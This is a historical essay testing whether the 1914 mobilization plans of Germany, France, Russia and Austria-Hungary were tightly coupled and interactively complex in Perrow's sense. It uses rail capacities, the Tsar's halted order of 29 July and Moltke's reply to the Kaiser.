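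Every government except Germany's could, at least on paper, have completed its mobilization and then kept its troops at the frontier while the diplomats talked. Joffre, the French chief of staff, later described his plan as one of concentration, with a general intention to attack once his forces had assembled. The German plan called for fighting to begin within about three days of the mobilization order, and each day of waiting after that would have given the Belgians more time to dig defenses.

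The attack missed its date by a wide margin, and the fighting for Liège ended only on 16 August, the fifteenth day of mobilization. Yet the main advance started at about the same time, because the armies that were to pass through Liège had only just finished arriving. The planners had set the deadline on the fourth day to preserve surprise, and the armies did not need the road on the fifth. The German plan left ten days between that deadline and the end of concentration, which absorbed most of the delay. Van Evera also judges that Liège fell in time. The start of the attack was tightly coupled to the order to mobilize, but its end was coupled much more loosely to the advance.

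This does not show that Germany could have waited comfortably. If the brigades had attacked a week later, against trenches and an alert garrison, the siege might have lasted weeks longer, and two armies would have been stuck behind it with their supplies piling up at Aachen. The schedule had enough slack for an attack that started on time and went badly, but probably not for one that started late.

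### The French plan and Joffre's warning

According to *1914 French mobilization*, France mobilized more than three million men in 17 days, from 2 to 18 August. Each man's assignment depended on his age and where he lived. The army and the railways had prepared everything under Plan XVII. Six large private companies ran most of the railways, and a 1903 agreement put their trains at the army's disposal in war. HuffPost's *The lamps are going out all over Europe*, a popular account, reports that French recruits usually had to take one train to a muster station and another to the front. It puts French mobilization at least two or three days behind the German. The dates roughly agree, since German concentration was to end on 15 August and the French movement on the 18th.

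Neither of those accounts gives the number of trains France used, so its spare capacity is harder to calculate than Germany's. Ham's *War by train timetable* gives an indirect measure: France had double track on 43 per cent of its lines, against 38 per cent in Germany and 27 per cent in Russia. More important for the order of steps, French planners had prepared a variation. According to the official *French Review of the War*, the concentration plan provided for two main areas of action, one between the Vosges and the Moselle and the other north of the line from Verdun to Toul, and allowed the transport to change accordingly. Joffre used this option on 2 August, which in Perrow's terms was a planned substitution. The review is not a neutral source on how flexible French planning was, since it also blames some of the failures of August on British slowness. But an army cannot plan a second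 set of rail movements overnight, so the change of 2 August is good evidence that the variation already existed.

In the last days of July, Joffre warned the cabinet that once German preparations had begun, France would lose "ten to twelve miles for each day of delay" in calling up its reservists. Van Evera takes the warning from Joffre's memoirs, which appeared in English in 1932, and dates it to 29 July.

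Ten to twelve miles is 16 to 19 kilometres, a little less than a day's march for infantry. Joffre was in effect telling the ministers that each day they hesitated would let the enemy advance almost a full day's march into France unopposed. That could not have been true of the first week. The German concentration trains were not due to start until the evening of the fifth day, and until then only a few brigades at peacetime strength guarded the common frontier. A day's delay would have mattered in the second week, when the German armies were complete and the French were still a day short. The ground France then lost would not have been a fixed distance per day, because it would have depended on where the Germans attacked and how well the troops already there could hold.

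The figure also helped Joffre press reluctant ministers for the order he wanted, because it measured delay in lost French soil. The ministers seem to have been willing to give up some ground. *Military Operations* records that on 30 July the government forbade anyone, even a patrol, to cross a line that ran on average 10 kilometres inside the frontier, in order to avoid an incident. That was more than half the distance Joffre said a day's delay would lose. In the end France made 2 August its first day of mobilization, the same as Germany, so his warning was never tested. It is better evidence of how a general staff pressed a cabinet than of how much a day was worth.

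### Russia

Russian mobilization was slower and came in stages. Men had farther to travel, and there were fewer railways to carry them. HuffPost's account describes six military districts along the western border, three facing Germany and three facing Austria-Hungary, with muster stations up to 200 miles behind the front. 1914-1918 Online's *Railways (Russian Empire)* (2014) describes a network too small for the country, with comparatively little traffic. Ham gives 14 trains a day for a Russian single-track line and 32 for a double-track one, compared with van Creveld's general figures of 40 and 60.

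The Russians partly made up for this with the number of lines. In *The First World War and the End of the Habsburg Monarchy, 1914–1918*, Rauchensteiner (2014) writes that they had five double and four single lines to the zone facing Austria-Hungary, which could carry 260 trains a day. At Ham's rates the nine lines would have carried 216. The estimates are close enough that both are credible, and the lines towards the frontier were perhaps better than the Russian average. According to Turner's *Russian mobilization 1914*, the initial plan assembled four armies against Austria-Hungary, while two more had their bases at Vilna and Warsaw.

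Russian units arrived over a long period, and the first could fight while later ones were still on the way. Derrick notes that the Russian force the Germans defeated at Tannenberg in August was larger than they had expected and had deployed fairly effectively. Because the Russian army could start with the units it had, it was more loosely coupled than the German right wing, which needed a fortress to fall before the rest of its forces could move. If a Russian corps from a distant province came three days late, the forces at the front would be somewhat weaker for those days, but they would not have to wait for it.

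Russia had slack in time but not in transport. With so few trains a day on each line, it had little chance of catching up after a halt. In the worked example, cutting the rate from 50 trains a day to 32 would stretch the same movement to 8.75 days, and if 32 was the most the line could carry, a lost day could not be made up.

Russian officials still sounded as urgent as Joffre. General Yanushkevich, the chief of the general staff, told the foreign minister that Russia was in danger of losing the war before it could unsheathe its sword. There was a sensible argument for this urgency, even though one day was a small part of so long a process. A slow mobilizer that starts a day late reaches every later stage a day late and cannot make up the time. How much that matters depends on whether the enemy can strike in the interval, and in July 1914 the German plan sent most of the army west.

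### Austria-Hungary

Austria-Hungary had two million soldiers to move and had to plan for a war against Serbia, Russia, or both. According to Rauchensteiner, fitting the plans for these possible wars together was the planners' most difficult task. The empire began building railways with the army in mind only in the 1880s, and a shortage of money and difficult terrain slowed the work. By 1914, four lines towards Serbia could carry 112 trains a day. The lines towards Russia could carry 153, while Russia could bring 260 to the same zone.

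The staff's railway experts calculated from this that their troops would be at a growing disadvantage from the fifteenth day of mobilization, because the Russians would unload 107 more trains a day than they could. That difference was about three-quarters of the trains a German corps needed. Since Russian numbers would overtake Austria-Hungary's on a roughly known date, a late start in Vienna would use up some of the days before it.

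Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the chief of the general staff, responded by moving the assembly area in Galicia back to the rivers San and Dniester. The move would shorten the train journeys, bring the armies closer together and make it harder for Russian cavalry to disrupt the unloading. To gain these few days, Conrad chose in peacetime to give up part of eastern Galicia at the start of a war. Joffre had presented a loss of territory as a catastrophe and an inevitable result of delay. The railway office did not object to the move, and Conrad's staff changed other parts of the plan from year to year.

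The Austro-Hungarian system ran badly in practice. Rauchensteiner writes that every train had to go at about the same speed, set by the weakest locomotives and the oldest brakes on the network. The staff had planned for 25 kilometres an hour, but the trains went at 18. At that speed a journey of 500 kilometres took 28 hours instead of 20, and a German train would have taken 17. A slow, uniform speed can provide slack, as it did in Germany, where the staff chose 30 kilometres an hour to leave room for problems. In Austria-Hungary the low speed was the fastest the worst equipment could manage, so a train that fell behind could not make up the time.

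In July 1914 it was still unclear how the various movements would fit together, but this confusion was not loose coupling. A loosely coupled railway has slack that a controller can use when a train breaks down, such as a free slot, a spare locomotive or a second route. An unfinished plan provides none of these, and the controller discovers conflicts between trains only as they occur.

### Judging the four plans

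| | Delay | Order of steps | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Very costly before the attack on Liège, moderately costly afterwards | Fixed in detail, with some units moving before they were complete | Some on most lines, probably little at Cologne |
| France | Moderately costly | Two prepared versions | Probably some, in a good network |
| Russia | Tolerable for any one unit, hard to recover for the whole | Staggered | Plenty of time, few trains |
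| Austria-Hungary | Costly, because of the Russian lead after day 15 | Not fully worked out | Very little |

The premise is most accurate on sequence, but it needs qualifying even there. Every plan had to bring a man to his depot before it could send his regiment to the front, and the Germans had decided which train went where within each day's traffic. But planners could depart from the usual order when they had a reason. Germany sent six brigades to Liège and seven more to guard the western border before their reservists had joined them. These brigades were understrength, which the planners evidently accepted. In Perrow's most tightly coupled systems, such as a chemical reaction, operators cannot change the order by accepting a weaker result.

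The German plan had slack, although it is the usual example of a rigid timetable. It ran on one of the best-prepared railways in Europe, with spare capacity on most lines and a train speed chosen to absorb disruptions. Because the plan was precise, the German staff could tell in advance which slots were free. The Austro-Hungarian plan was much less precise and had far less slack, and in some cases its staff did not know which slots they needed.

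The staffs' statements are least reliable on the subject of delay, because nearly all of them came from officers who wanted an order signed. Van Evera estimates that a state could gain at most two to four days by mobilizing first, since its rivals noticed the preparations within hours and responded in a day or two. HuffPost's account gives Germany a lead of about the same size over France, so a delay of a few days could have cancelled it. Senior officers disagreed about how much a few days mattered. Moltke told the Austrians on 30 July that every hour of delay made things worse. Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, thought Germany could begin two or three days after Russia and Austria-Hungary because it would still finish sooner, though he argued for striking first at other moments in the crisis. Russian general mobilization began on 31 July and German mobilization on 2 August,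 which was within the delay Falkenhayn considered acceptable.

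## Whether one part of a plan could be stopped or changed

In July 1914, some leaders asked their generals to carry out one part of a plan without the rest, or to send an army to a different frontier from the one its staff had chosen. The generals' replies are the main evidence for the premise that nobody could change or cancel one part of a plan without disrupting the others.

"It cannot be changed" could mean three things in these exchanges. The change might be physically impossible, because no arrangement of trains and men would produce it in the time left. It might be possible but seriously disruptive, with lost days, missing supplies or an undefended frontier. Or an officer who opposed the change might tell a minister who could not check that it was impossible. Only the first two are signs of tight coupling in Perrow's sense. The third shows who had influence with the ruler, although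 a ruler who believes the claim is just as constrained.

In practice the three are hard to tell apart. An officer may sincerely call a change impossible when it would be possible but very damaging, and a change that a staff could make with a month's notice may be impossible overnight. Judging each case therefore requires knowing what each leader asked for, how much warning he gave and what came to light afterwards.

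### Four Russian districts or the whole army

Sazonov wanted a partial mobilization of the Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan military districts, which could supply thirteen army corps. It would have excluded the Warsaw district, which bordered both Germany and Austria-Hungary. On 24 July Yanushkevich, the chief of the general staff, ordered Dobrorolski to report on the plan.

Dobrorolski published his account of that meeting in 1921, and the German archivist Frantz summarized it soon afterwards in *Die russische Mobilmachung 1914*. The staff's plans for 1914 did not include a partial mobilization. Dobrorolski warned his chief that they would have to improvise a completely new deployment against Austria-Hungary. Because the Warsaw district would not be mobilized, Russia would also have no mobilized troops along the northern edge of Galicia.

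Frantz also explained how a partial mobilization would wreck a later general one. Many units from the Moscow and Kazan districts had their assembly areas inside the Warsaw district, on the Prussian or Galician border. Moscow and Kazan also covered the populous Russian heartland, where most of the reservists for other districts lived. If Moscow mobilized alone, its reservists assigned to a regiment in Poland would report to their depots before the regiment had been ordered to mobilize. The staff could hold them back, or send them to units for which it had no plan. If the general order arrived several days later, some of the men and the trains that had carried them would be in the wrong place.

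Only one of these objections, the misplaced reservists, involves coupling, in which a change to one part harms another. The lack of a plan reflected earlier staff work, and the gap north of Galicia was a strategic weakness that a government might accept for the sake of peace. The reservists would do harm only if a general mobilization followed, so the technical argument rested on a political forecast that Germany would join the war, which Dobrorolski thought nearly certain.

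The senior officers disagreed about how much a partial mobilization would disrupt a later general one. Van Evera quotes Yanushkevich as telling Sazonov that general mobilization "could not be put into operation" once a partial one had begun. General Sukhomlinov, the war minister, told the Tsar only that the army would need much time to restore normal conditions before any further mobilization. General Denikin, who was not one of the decision-makers, later called the partial mobilization a "pure improvisation". He was right, but that doesn't settle how well it would have worked.

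*Russian mobilization* includes the French ambassador's account of a visit from a Russian foreign ministry official at eleven at night on 29 July. Startled to hear that Russia meant to begin a general mobilization in secret, the ambassador asked whether it could stop at a partial one for the time being. The official replied that a council of the highest officers had ruled this out on the same technical grounds, and that if Germany then entered the war, Russia could not defend Poland or the border with East Prussia. The civilians were by now repeating the soldiers' reasoning, and nothing suggests that anyone outside the army had checked it.

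### The order stopped at the telegraph office

The events of that evening come closest to testing the premise. The staff had drawn up orders for both general and partial mobilization for the Tsar on the evening of 28 July. The next morning Yanushkevich handed Dobrorolski the general order, signed by the Tsar and naming 30 July as the first day. Dobrorolski spent most of the day collecting the signatures of three ministers. The historian Dominic Lieven, drawing on the same memoir, describes the interior minister praying in his study and the navy minister refusing to believe that Russia would fight Germany, because the fleet was in no condition to do so.

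At about half past nine Dobrorolski was at the central telegraph office, ready to send the order, when Yanushkevich telephoned and told him to hold it because the Tsar had decided on partial mobilization instead. The partial order went out at about midnight. Yanushkevich passed on a message from the Tsar, who took full responsibility and said the soldiers had done all they could to persuade him.

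The change lasted less than a day. On 30 July Yanushkevich convinced Sazonov that partial mobilization was also politically dangerous, because Germany might extract a promise of neutrality from France and then attack while Russia was stuck partway through mobilizing. Sazonov saw the Tsar, and at about one o'clock he telephoned Yanushkevich to say that he could send the order for general mobilization after all. He told Yanushkevich to "disappear for the whole day" afterwards, presumably so that nobody could reach him to change the order again. The order went out a few minutes after six.

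The Tsar had thus moved down a step, from general to partial mobilization, which Bracken's image of a ratchet does not allow for. This apparently delayed general mobilization by one day, moving its first day from 30 to 31 July. But the Tsar stopped the message before anyone had sent it. No continental government in 1914 sent out a general mobilization order and then tried to recall it, so how a recall would have gone is unknown.

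The cancellation did not stop every corps from mobilizing, either. On 29 July Yanushkevich had telegraphed Warsaw that the next day would be the first of general mobilization, and Frantz assumed that the other districts received the same notice. In Grodno General Scheidemann mobilized his corps on 30 July, before any valid general order existed. Frantz thought Scheidemann had probably acted too eagerly on the advance warning. Other commanders may have made similar mistakes, but Frantz could not show that the staff wanted them to.

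The foreign ministry official's visit to the French ambassador is harder to explain, because it came an hour and a half after Dobrorolski's telephone call. The official may not have heard that the plan had changed. After the war, another story circulated that Sukhomlinov and Yanushkevich had ignored the Tsar's wish and let the general mobilization go ahead. Dobrorolski denied this, but he had been part of the same staff. The telegram to Warsaw gives his account some support on the central point, because it independently confirms that the staff expected to start a general mobilization on 30 July.

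Russia then ordered a general mobilization on top of a partial one, which its officers had said would be ruinous. The two orders came eighteen hours apart. Yanushkevich's statement to Sazonov was wrong as worded, because the general mobilization did go into operation. Dobrorolski's narrower warning was about a gap of several days, and it remains untested because few reservists can have gone far in eighteen hours.

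### How the Russian objections look in hindsight

Dobrorolski later softened the claim. According to Tarasov's *Мобилизация как провокация* ("Mobilization as a Provocation", 2023), he wrote in a book published in Moscow in 1929 that Russia could technically have mobilized the four districts without delay, but that a general mobilization afterwards might have ended in a logistical disaster. He had considered war with both Germany and Austria-Hungary the most likely outcome because of their close alliance. By this account, partial mobilization was physically possible but very risky, and the risk depended on what Germany did next.

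The difficulty also came partly from the staff's unfinished reforms. Dobrorolski reported that Russia intended to improve its procedure by the end of 1914 so that each military district could mobilize by itself. If the crisis had come a year later, the Tsar might have had the option he wanted. 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)* notes that the mobilization schedule of 1890 already contained two versions, one of them for a main German attack on Russia. The two versions were for different German moves, and neither covered a war with Austria-Hungary alone, but they show that a Russian staff could plan for more than one case when it saw a reason to.

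Van Evera offers an explanation of why the Russian staff had no plan for a partial mobilization in 1914. If the staff thought a partial mobilization dangerous, it would not want to prepare one, because a minister who knew of the plan might order it. Officers who had left it unprepared would also stress how hard it was to improvise. Van Evera cites earlier suggestions that the Russian officers exaggerated the difficulty. He acknowledges that he has little direct evidence of what they were thinking, and his account may make them seem more calculating than they were. A busy staff can fail to prepare for a case because it considers the case unlikely.

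There is better evidence that senior officers did not always tell ministers what they believed. Sukhomlinov took a hard line in official meetings during the crisis but informally made sure that Sazonov knew how weak Russia was. The French general Castelnau, Joffre's deputy, told his government that the strategic moment would never be better, although a letter he wrote to his son on 28 July shows that he thought the army would be readier in a year. Both examples come from Marc Trachtenberg's essay in Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), *New Light on 1914*. Neither man was discussing railways, but both fitted their advice to the audience, which is reason enough to treat a general's claim that changing a plan was "impossible" as part of an argument.

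Frantz, who worked at the Reichsarchiv, the German state archive, blamed the Russian order for unleashing the world war. His agreement with Dobrorolski on the technical point is useful evidence because it did not suit his own case. He accepted Dobrorolski's claim that a partial mobilization would have wrecked the general one, and wrote that the rigid Russian procedure left general mobilization as the only way out. He disputed the political forecast, arguing that the Russian staff must have known Germany would answer a general mobilization by opening hostilities at once, and that Dobrorolski had given no grounds for assuming the Central Powers wanted war anyway.

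### Who said that there was no going back

The 1985 article in The New York Review of Books attributed the saying about the button and "no going back" to "a Russian general at the time". In the full quotation, the general says that the moment, once chosen, "determines mechanically the beginning of war".

Dobrorolski is the most likely author. The reviewer had named him a few sentences earlier as the horrified head of the mobilization section, and the words describe that section's work. An omission mark joins two passages, so the source was probably a printed text rather than an overheard remark. No firmer proof of authorship has turned up. If he is the author, "at the time" is wrong, because he wrote the words in 1921, seven years after the crisis, as a defeated general in exile.

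Dobrorolski emigrated to the new Yugoslav kingdom after the Whites lost the Russian civil war. His memoir came out in Belgrade in 1921, in German in 1922 and in French in 1923, and he later complained that the foreign press had used it in polemics about who was guilty of the war. He turned against continuing the fight with the Bolsheviks and contributed to a pro-Soviet journal in Berlin, and other émigrés shunned him. In 1925 he moved to the Soviet Union, where the 1929 book appeared, and in 1933 he killed himself. He therefore had reasons to shape his recollections in more than one direction, and the two published versions differ on the point at issue.

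Translation has also distorted the memoir. Tarasov traces another much-quoted line, in which Dobrorolski wrote that after the decisions of 24 and 25 July the war was already a foregone conclusion. The Russian phrase is impersonal and fatalistic, and could even mean that Germany had settled the matter. The German and French versions turned it into a "decided thing". Sean McMeekin and Christopher Clark worked from those translations, and their English versions make it sound as though the Russian government had decided on war. McMeekin relied heavily on the line to argue that diplomacy no longer mattered after that date. Clark read it more cautiously, as a sign that the choices were narrowing. Tarasov thinks Dobrorolski was mainly presenting himself as the one officer who had foreseen everything. If the button saying reached English by the same route, its wording deserves similar caution.

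Two other historians, Anthony Heywood and Bruce Menning, found that Russia's orders of 24 and 25 July were meant to make the army ready but stopped short of calling up the troops. The measures included no order to move units towards the frontier and no movement by rail. Russia therefore had a stage of readiness between peace and mobilization.

The saying also fits poorly with the rest of the memoir. The man who probably wrote that there was no going back had been in the telegraph office when his chief reversed course. He could have meant that a ruler is free to change his mind until the telegram is sent and bound afterwards. That reading is consistent with what he saw on 29 July, but it is a much smaller claim than the one people usually quote him for.

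### Wilhelm II and the eastern front

On 1 August, Wilhelm II came to believe that Britain might keep France neutral, which would leave Germany with only Russia to fight. He asked Moltke whether the army could go east instead of west. Moltke replied that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised", and that if the Kaiser insisted, he would have a disorganized mob without supplies instead of an army ready for battle. Van Evera takes this reply from Barbara Tuchman.

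Moltke shifted between two meanings of "cannot" in this answer. He first said the change was impossible, then described what would happen if they made it. Turning the army into a mob without supplies would be very damaging, perhaps fatal, but that does not make the change physically impossible.

According to Weapons and Warfare, the Kaiser told King George V that day that for "technical reasons" he could no longer countermand mobilization. But if France offered neutrality under a British guarantee, he would not attack it and would use his troops elsewhere. His foreign ministry asked its ambassador in Paris to keep France quiet for the time being, although France had already ordered mobilization at four o'clock.

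That message separates calling up the army from deciding where it would fight, and the timetable supports this. A German corps mobilized in its home district whichever enemy it was going to meet, and the concentration trains were not due to start until the evening of 6 August. On the evening of 1 August, then, Moltke had five days before most of the army was committed to a front. The exceptions were the troops bound for Luxembourg and Liège. Stopping them would have meant giving up the plan against France, which the Kaiser wanted to do.

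Five days is very little time to write a new timetable, though, and the staff had no current one to fall back on. It had kept up a separate plan for deployment in the east until April 1913 and then dropped it. Moltke was probably right that his officers could not improvise such a movement, but they needed to improvise because of that decision by his own staff. The railways themselves made this part of the system tight to a lesser degree than the staff's failure to prepare an alternative, which would have taken a few more months of office work each year.

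The strongest challenge to Moltke's answer came from Hermann von Staabs, a retired general of infantry who had headed the general staff's railway department. In *Aufmarsch nach zwei Fronten* ("Deployment on Two Fronts"), Staabs (1925) worked from the operational plans of 1871 to 1914. According to Weapons and Warfare, he used tables and charts to show how Germany could have moved four armies from the west to fight in the east.

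Seven of Germany's eight armies were due to go west, so Staabs's scheme to move four of them east would have left three to watch France. He and Moltke could both be right, since Moltke was talking about moving the whole army and Staabs about moving a little over half of the western force. Moving four armies might have been enough for the Kaiser's purpose, and Moltke could have offered this sort of compromise if he had been looking for a way to do what the Kaiser asked.

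By a rough calculation, Staabs's figure does not seem absurd. If each army had four ordinary corps, the four armies would need about 2,240 trains. Six double lines at the average western rate could carry them in a little over seven days, and four lines in eleven. The numbers of corps and lines are assumptions for illustration. For comparison, the planned western concentration took about nine days. But many trains to the east would have had farther to go, and their cars would have come back later for the next load, so the real movement would have been slower than this estimate.

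Staabs's book is good evidence that a workable timetable was physically possible, but much weaker evidence that the general staff could have produced one that week. He drew his up eleven years later, with no deadline. The staff would have had to produce theirs in five days, check it against the bridges and junctions, and get it to every regional railway authority while those offices were running the mobilization trains. One overlooked conflict at a junction could have stopped a whole line.

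Staabs's motives also need weighing. He had once headed the railway department, and he had reason to resent Moltke's refusal, which implied that the department could not have coped. His book, which made Moltke look timid, also had a ready audience in 1925, at the height of a campaign against Moltke. *Inventing the Schlieffen Plan*, by Zuber, explains that from 1920 onwards retired officers, including Groener and Kuhl, published semi-official histories claiming that Moltke's predecessor, Schlieffen, had left a nearly infallible plan and that Moltke had spoiled it. The first volume of the official history, published in the same year as Staabs's book, made the same argument. Zuber has a thesis of his own to defend, but the campaign he describes is not in doubt.

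Moltke also had motives for rejecting the Kaiser's idea, since he was committed to defeating France first and had pressed for war sooner rather than later. If he had thought the idea sound, he would have had reason to look for a partial solution, and there is no sign that he did. His answer is best understood as a sincere judgement that the change would do too much damage, which he presented as an impossibility because he did not want to encourage the Kaiser. A more flexible German plan might not have kept the peace anyway, since the British offer soon proved to be a misunderstanding.

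### Austria-Hungary and the choice between two fronts

Austria-Hungary had to decide how much of its army to send against Serbia when Russia was also an enemy. Trachtenberg notes that Moltke asked the Austrians at the last minute to put their main strength against Russia and not to disperse it by attacking Serbia at the same time. They refused. The two staffs had reached some loose understandings in 1909, but did not work out anything precise during the crisis.

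On 29 July Conrad warned that any delay might expose the forces in Galicia to a full Russian offensive while they were still deploying. This danger gave his staff a strong reason to do as Moltke asked. But the staff was also fighting the war it had wanted, against Serbia, and by then its southward movements were under way. Units on their way to the Danube could have gone to Galicia only by turning round or by finishing the journey and coming back, in competition with trains that were already running. The timetable therefore gives some support to the claim that a change would have been very disruptive, though the staff may have refused more because it wanted to fight Serbia than because of the trains.

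Austria-Hungary's mobilization was also a more severe test of Dobrorolski's warning than Russia's. Its partial and general mobilizations came six days apart, whereas the Russian orders were eighteen hours apart. The movements that followed were slow and poorly coordinated, as Dobrorolski had predicted for a general mobilization laid over a partial one. The comparison is imperfect because trains on those railways would have run late under any plan. Still, Austria-Hungary, which had to prepare for two wars without knowing which it would fight, is the clearest example in 1914 of one part of a plan disturbing another.

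The coupling between the two allies, however, was loose. In May 1914 Conrad had asked Moltke what he would do if he had no luck in the west and the Russians attacked in the east. Moltke shrugged and said he would do what he could, since Germany had no superiority over the French. The two staffs depended on each other for survival, but they had left the most important contingency to goodwill. In July neither could make the other change its plan, and the loose coupling only weakened both.

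### Stepping back in 1912

The great powers stayed out when Serbia and its neighbours fought two wars close to the Austro-Hungarian border in 1912 and 1913. If a military measure could not be undone, Russia and Austria-Hungary should have gone to war during that crisis. Trachtenberg reports that France several times thought the Russians too submissive in those years, and that in late 1912 the French war minister was annoyed that Russia would not take a tougher line over Serbia.

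The argument inside the Russian government that November ran the opposite way from that of 1914. Sukhomlinov pressed for military measures that the prime minister, Vladimir Kokovtsov, thought might well lead to war. Sukhomlinov answered that war was unavoidable and that it would be advantageous to begin it soon. The next day most of the ministers seemed to side with Sukhomlinov. The main source is Kokovtsov's memoirs, published in 1935, which Lieven advises against accepting uncritically, though he does not suggest that they misrepresent Sukhomlinov's position.

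According to McMeekin, Kokovtsov raised the same objection that Dobrorolski raised in 1914, that mobilizing against Austria-Hungary alone was technically impossible without the Warsaw railway junction. Kokovtsov wanted to prevent war and Dobrorolski thought war was coming, so their agreement is some evidence that the difficulty was real. But each man also had other reasons to dislike the measure he was objecting to. Sukhomlinov had pressed for risky measures in 1912 and apparently gave the difficulty little weight, but in 1914 he told the Tsar that a partial mobilization would take a long time to undo.

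## Whether the plans interacted in unexpected ways

The staffs foresaw most of their difficulties in July 1914. Dobrorolski warned that a partial mobilization would spoil a later general one before anyone had ordered either, and the Austro-Hungarian railway experts knew roughly on which day the Russians would overtake them. Such predictable trouble may be a sign of tight coupling, but it is poor evidence of interactive complexity, in which parts affect one another in hidden or unfamiliar ways. The premise that the states' measures set one another off in ways their leaders did not foresee needs evidence about what each government knew of the others.

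### Railways and armies on Perrow's chart

Perrow's chart, which he reprinted in *Accidents, Normal*, plots systems by their coupling and interactions. Rail transport is in the corner for tight, linear systems. Trains must keep their order and distance, but a fault is usually easy to find, and its effects spread along the line in a way everyone can follow. Military early warning and "military adventures" have separate entries, so Perrow did not treat war as a single kind of system. By his criteria, the warning systems that produced the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are tight and complex. A campaign in the field is also complex but much looser, because a commander can wait, change his route or use other troops.

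In *Organizational Systems Theory and Command and Control Concepts*, a student paper for the US Army War College, Shoults (2013) used the chart to sort military operations. He classed the higher levels of mobilization and deployment as tightly coupled and linear, and argued that headquarters should control them in detail because local improvisation would cause bottlenecks. His example of a tightly coupled and complex operation was Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise that ended with a simulated release of nuclear weapons. In his account, the exercise was so realistic that Soviet leaders suspected a real first strike and put their nuclear forces on alert. Shoults had modern American overseas deployments in mind, and he admitted that people could argue indefinitely about the exact placements. But the difference that matters for 1914 is that a mobilization has one headquarters and one timetable,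 whereas the danger in Able Archer came from how one side interpreted the other's actions.

If mobilization resembles rail transport, a single army's timetable is not prone to system accidents, and the events of August 1914 fit that conclusion. The German railways delivered their two million men at about the time the staff had planned. Austria-Hungary's movements went badly, but mostly for familiar reasons, such as old brakes and two overlapping mobilizations. Its staff discovered some conflicts between trains only as they occurred, which comes closest to interactive complexity within one army, but these conflicts only made trains late.

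The case for complexity therefore has to rest on the links between states. Perrow came to think that his theory suits single systems with fixed connections, which counts against applying it to five governments. But in *Accidents, Normal* he also approved of an extension by Lee Clarke, who studied the dioxin contamination of a government building in Binghamton, New York. The contamination was a component failure accident. Several public and private organizations then fought over its cause, who was responsible and who should control the cleanup, and their interactions produced a cascade of further failures. Perrow concluded that a whole field of organizations, like a single one, can have a system accident. The powers of 1914 were a field of this kind, because alliances and the fear of one another's armies connected them.

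The table below applies Perrow's eight signs of complexity to a single timetable and to the links between states. The entries are judgements, since Perrow gave no way to measure the signs.

| Sign of complexity | Inside one army's timetable | Between the states |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Little | The Warsaw district bordered both Germany and Austria-Hungary, so troops there threatened both |
| Common-mode connections | A few, such as the bridge at Cologne | One Russian measure affected Vienna and Berlin together |
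| Interconnected subsystems | Units shared lines and cars | Alliances, and a German plan that met a Russian threat by attacking France |
| Limited substitutions | Marked | Marked, since Germany had only one current plan |
| Feedback loops | Few | One side's preparations gave the other a reason to hurry |
| Multiple and interacting controls | Few | The same order readied an army and sent a diplomatic message |
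| Indirect information | Little, since the staff ran its own trains | Agents' reports and ministers' assurances |
| Limited understanding | Little among railway officers | Disputed |

The links between states show most of the signs of complex interaction, so surprises were possible, but this does not prove that anyone was surprised. Historians disagree most about the last row of the table.

### From the Russian preparations to the German ultimatum

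The chain began on 24 and 25 July, when the Russian government decided on measures short of mobilization that would let it mobilize faster when the time came. It hoped to keep these preparations secret. Marc Trachtenberg, in his essay in Jervis and colleagues, quotes Christopher Clark's judgement that they were "highly likely (if not certain)" to escalate the crisis.

Even with the whole record available, writers still confuse these preparations with the partial mobilization that followed. The Common Reader's *Causes At War*, for example, dates the partial mobilization to 25 July, four days before the order went out. A German observer working from scattered reports could easily have made the same mistake.

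Germany soon learned of the Russian measures. Bethmann Hollweg warned Russia on 26 July and again on the 29th. The historian Ulrich Trumpener, whose 1976 article Trachtenberg draws on, found that the army authorities in Berlin knew considerably more about the scope and pace of these measures than the published diplomatic documents suggest. The generals may have known more than the chancellor, or the army's reports may only have failed to reach the published collections. Either way, the generals who pressed for action were responding to real information about Russia.

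Meanwhile, Russian diplomats took a milder tone. On 27 July Sazonov told the German ambassador, Friedrich Pourtalès, that the powers should build "a golden bridge for Austria" and that there had to be a way to teach Serbia a lesson while sparing its sovereign rights. At about the same time, he cabled his ambassador in Paris that Russia would reject any pressure for moderation. Trachtenberg thinks the conciliatory tone may have been a tactic to keep Germany quiet while Russia prepared, though he also allows that negotiations could have revealed what Sazonov was willing to accept. Berlin therefore had to decide whether to believe the foreign minister's reassurances or the alarming reports from its own intelligence.

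The reports mattered because the German plan depended on Russia mobilizing slowly. Germany meant to leave its eastern border lightly defended while most of its army defeated France, and each day of hidden Russian preparation shortened the time available. Activity at Russian depots therefore put pressure on Germany's timetable for invading Belgium. Moltke wrote in a 28 July memorandum that the military situation was becoming "from day to day more unfavorable for us".

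On 29 July Sazonov falsely assured Pourtalès that Russia was taking no steps against Germany. Russia's partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary was no longer secret by then, and it at first made the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, more cautious. He had let Austria-Hungary go ahead because he thought Russia was bluffing. Once he knew of the partial mobilization, he telegraphed Vienna at three in the morning on 30 July, demanding that it accept a negotiated settlement and refusing to let Austria-Hungary drag Germany "into a world conflagration".

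Bracken's ratchet does not allow for a military measure leading to a step back, as this one had. Trachtenberg explains the effect with an argument from the economist Thomas Schelling, who described a crisis as a competition in taking risks. On this view, a government learns that its opponent is serious only when the opponent does something dangerous. There had been hardly any serious negotiation before 29 July, and the threat of war started it. But the same measures can persuade a government that its rival is irreconcilable and that it should fight now rather than later. Trachtenberg thinks Bethmann Hollweg felt both pressures on the night of 29 July, and that nobody could have predicted which would prevail.

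The last steps were much less ambiguous. On 30 July the French urged Russia to claim that it was slowing its preparations while continuing them. That evening the Russian staff sent out the order for general mobilization, and officials posted the decree around St Petersburg overnight. Mental Floss' *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia* describes Pourtalès storming into the foreign ministry on the morning of 31 July, waving a copy printed on red paper. General mobilization was the step most likely to bring war and also the hardest to hide, because a government can order fortress repairs or recall officers in secret but has to tell reservists to report.

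Germany responded the same day by declaring imminent danger of war and sending Russia its twelve-hour ultimatum. The German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders had been waiting for the Russian order and were pleased by it, because they wanted Russia to appear the aggressor. Trachtenberg objects that Fischer paid too little attention to the earlier Russian measures, which had given the German generals a real reason to hurry. On either account, Germany had prepared its answer to Russian general mobilization in advance. The events that resemble interactive complexity came earlier, between 25 and 29 July, when Russia was preparing in secret and Germany was guessing what the preparations meant.

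### Who understood the links

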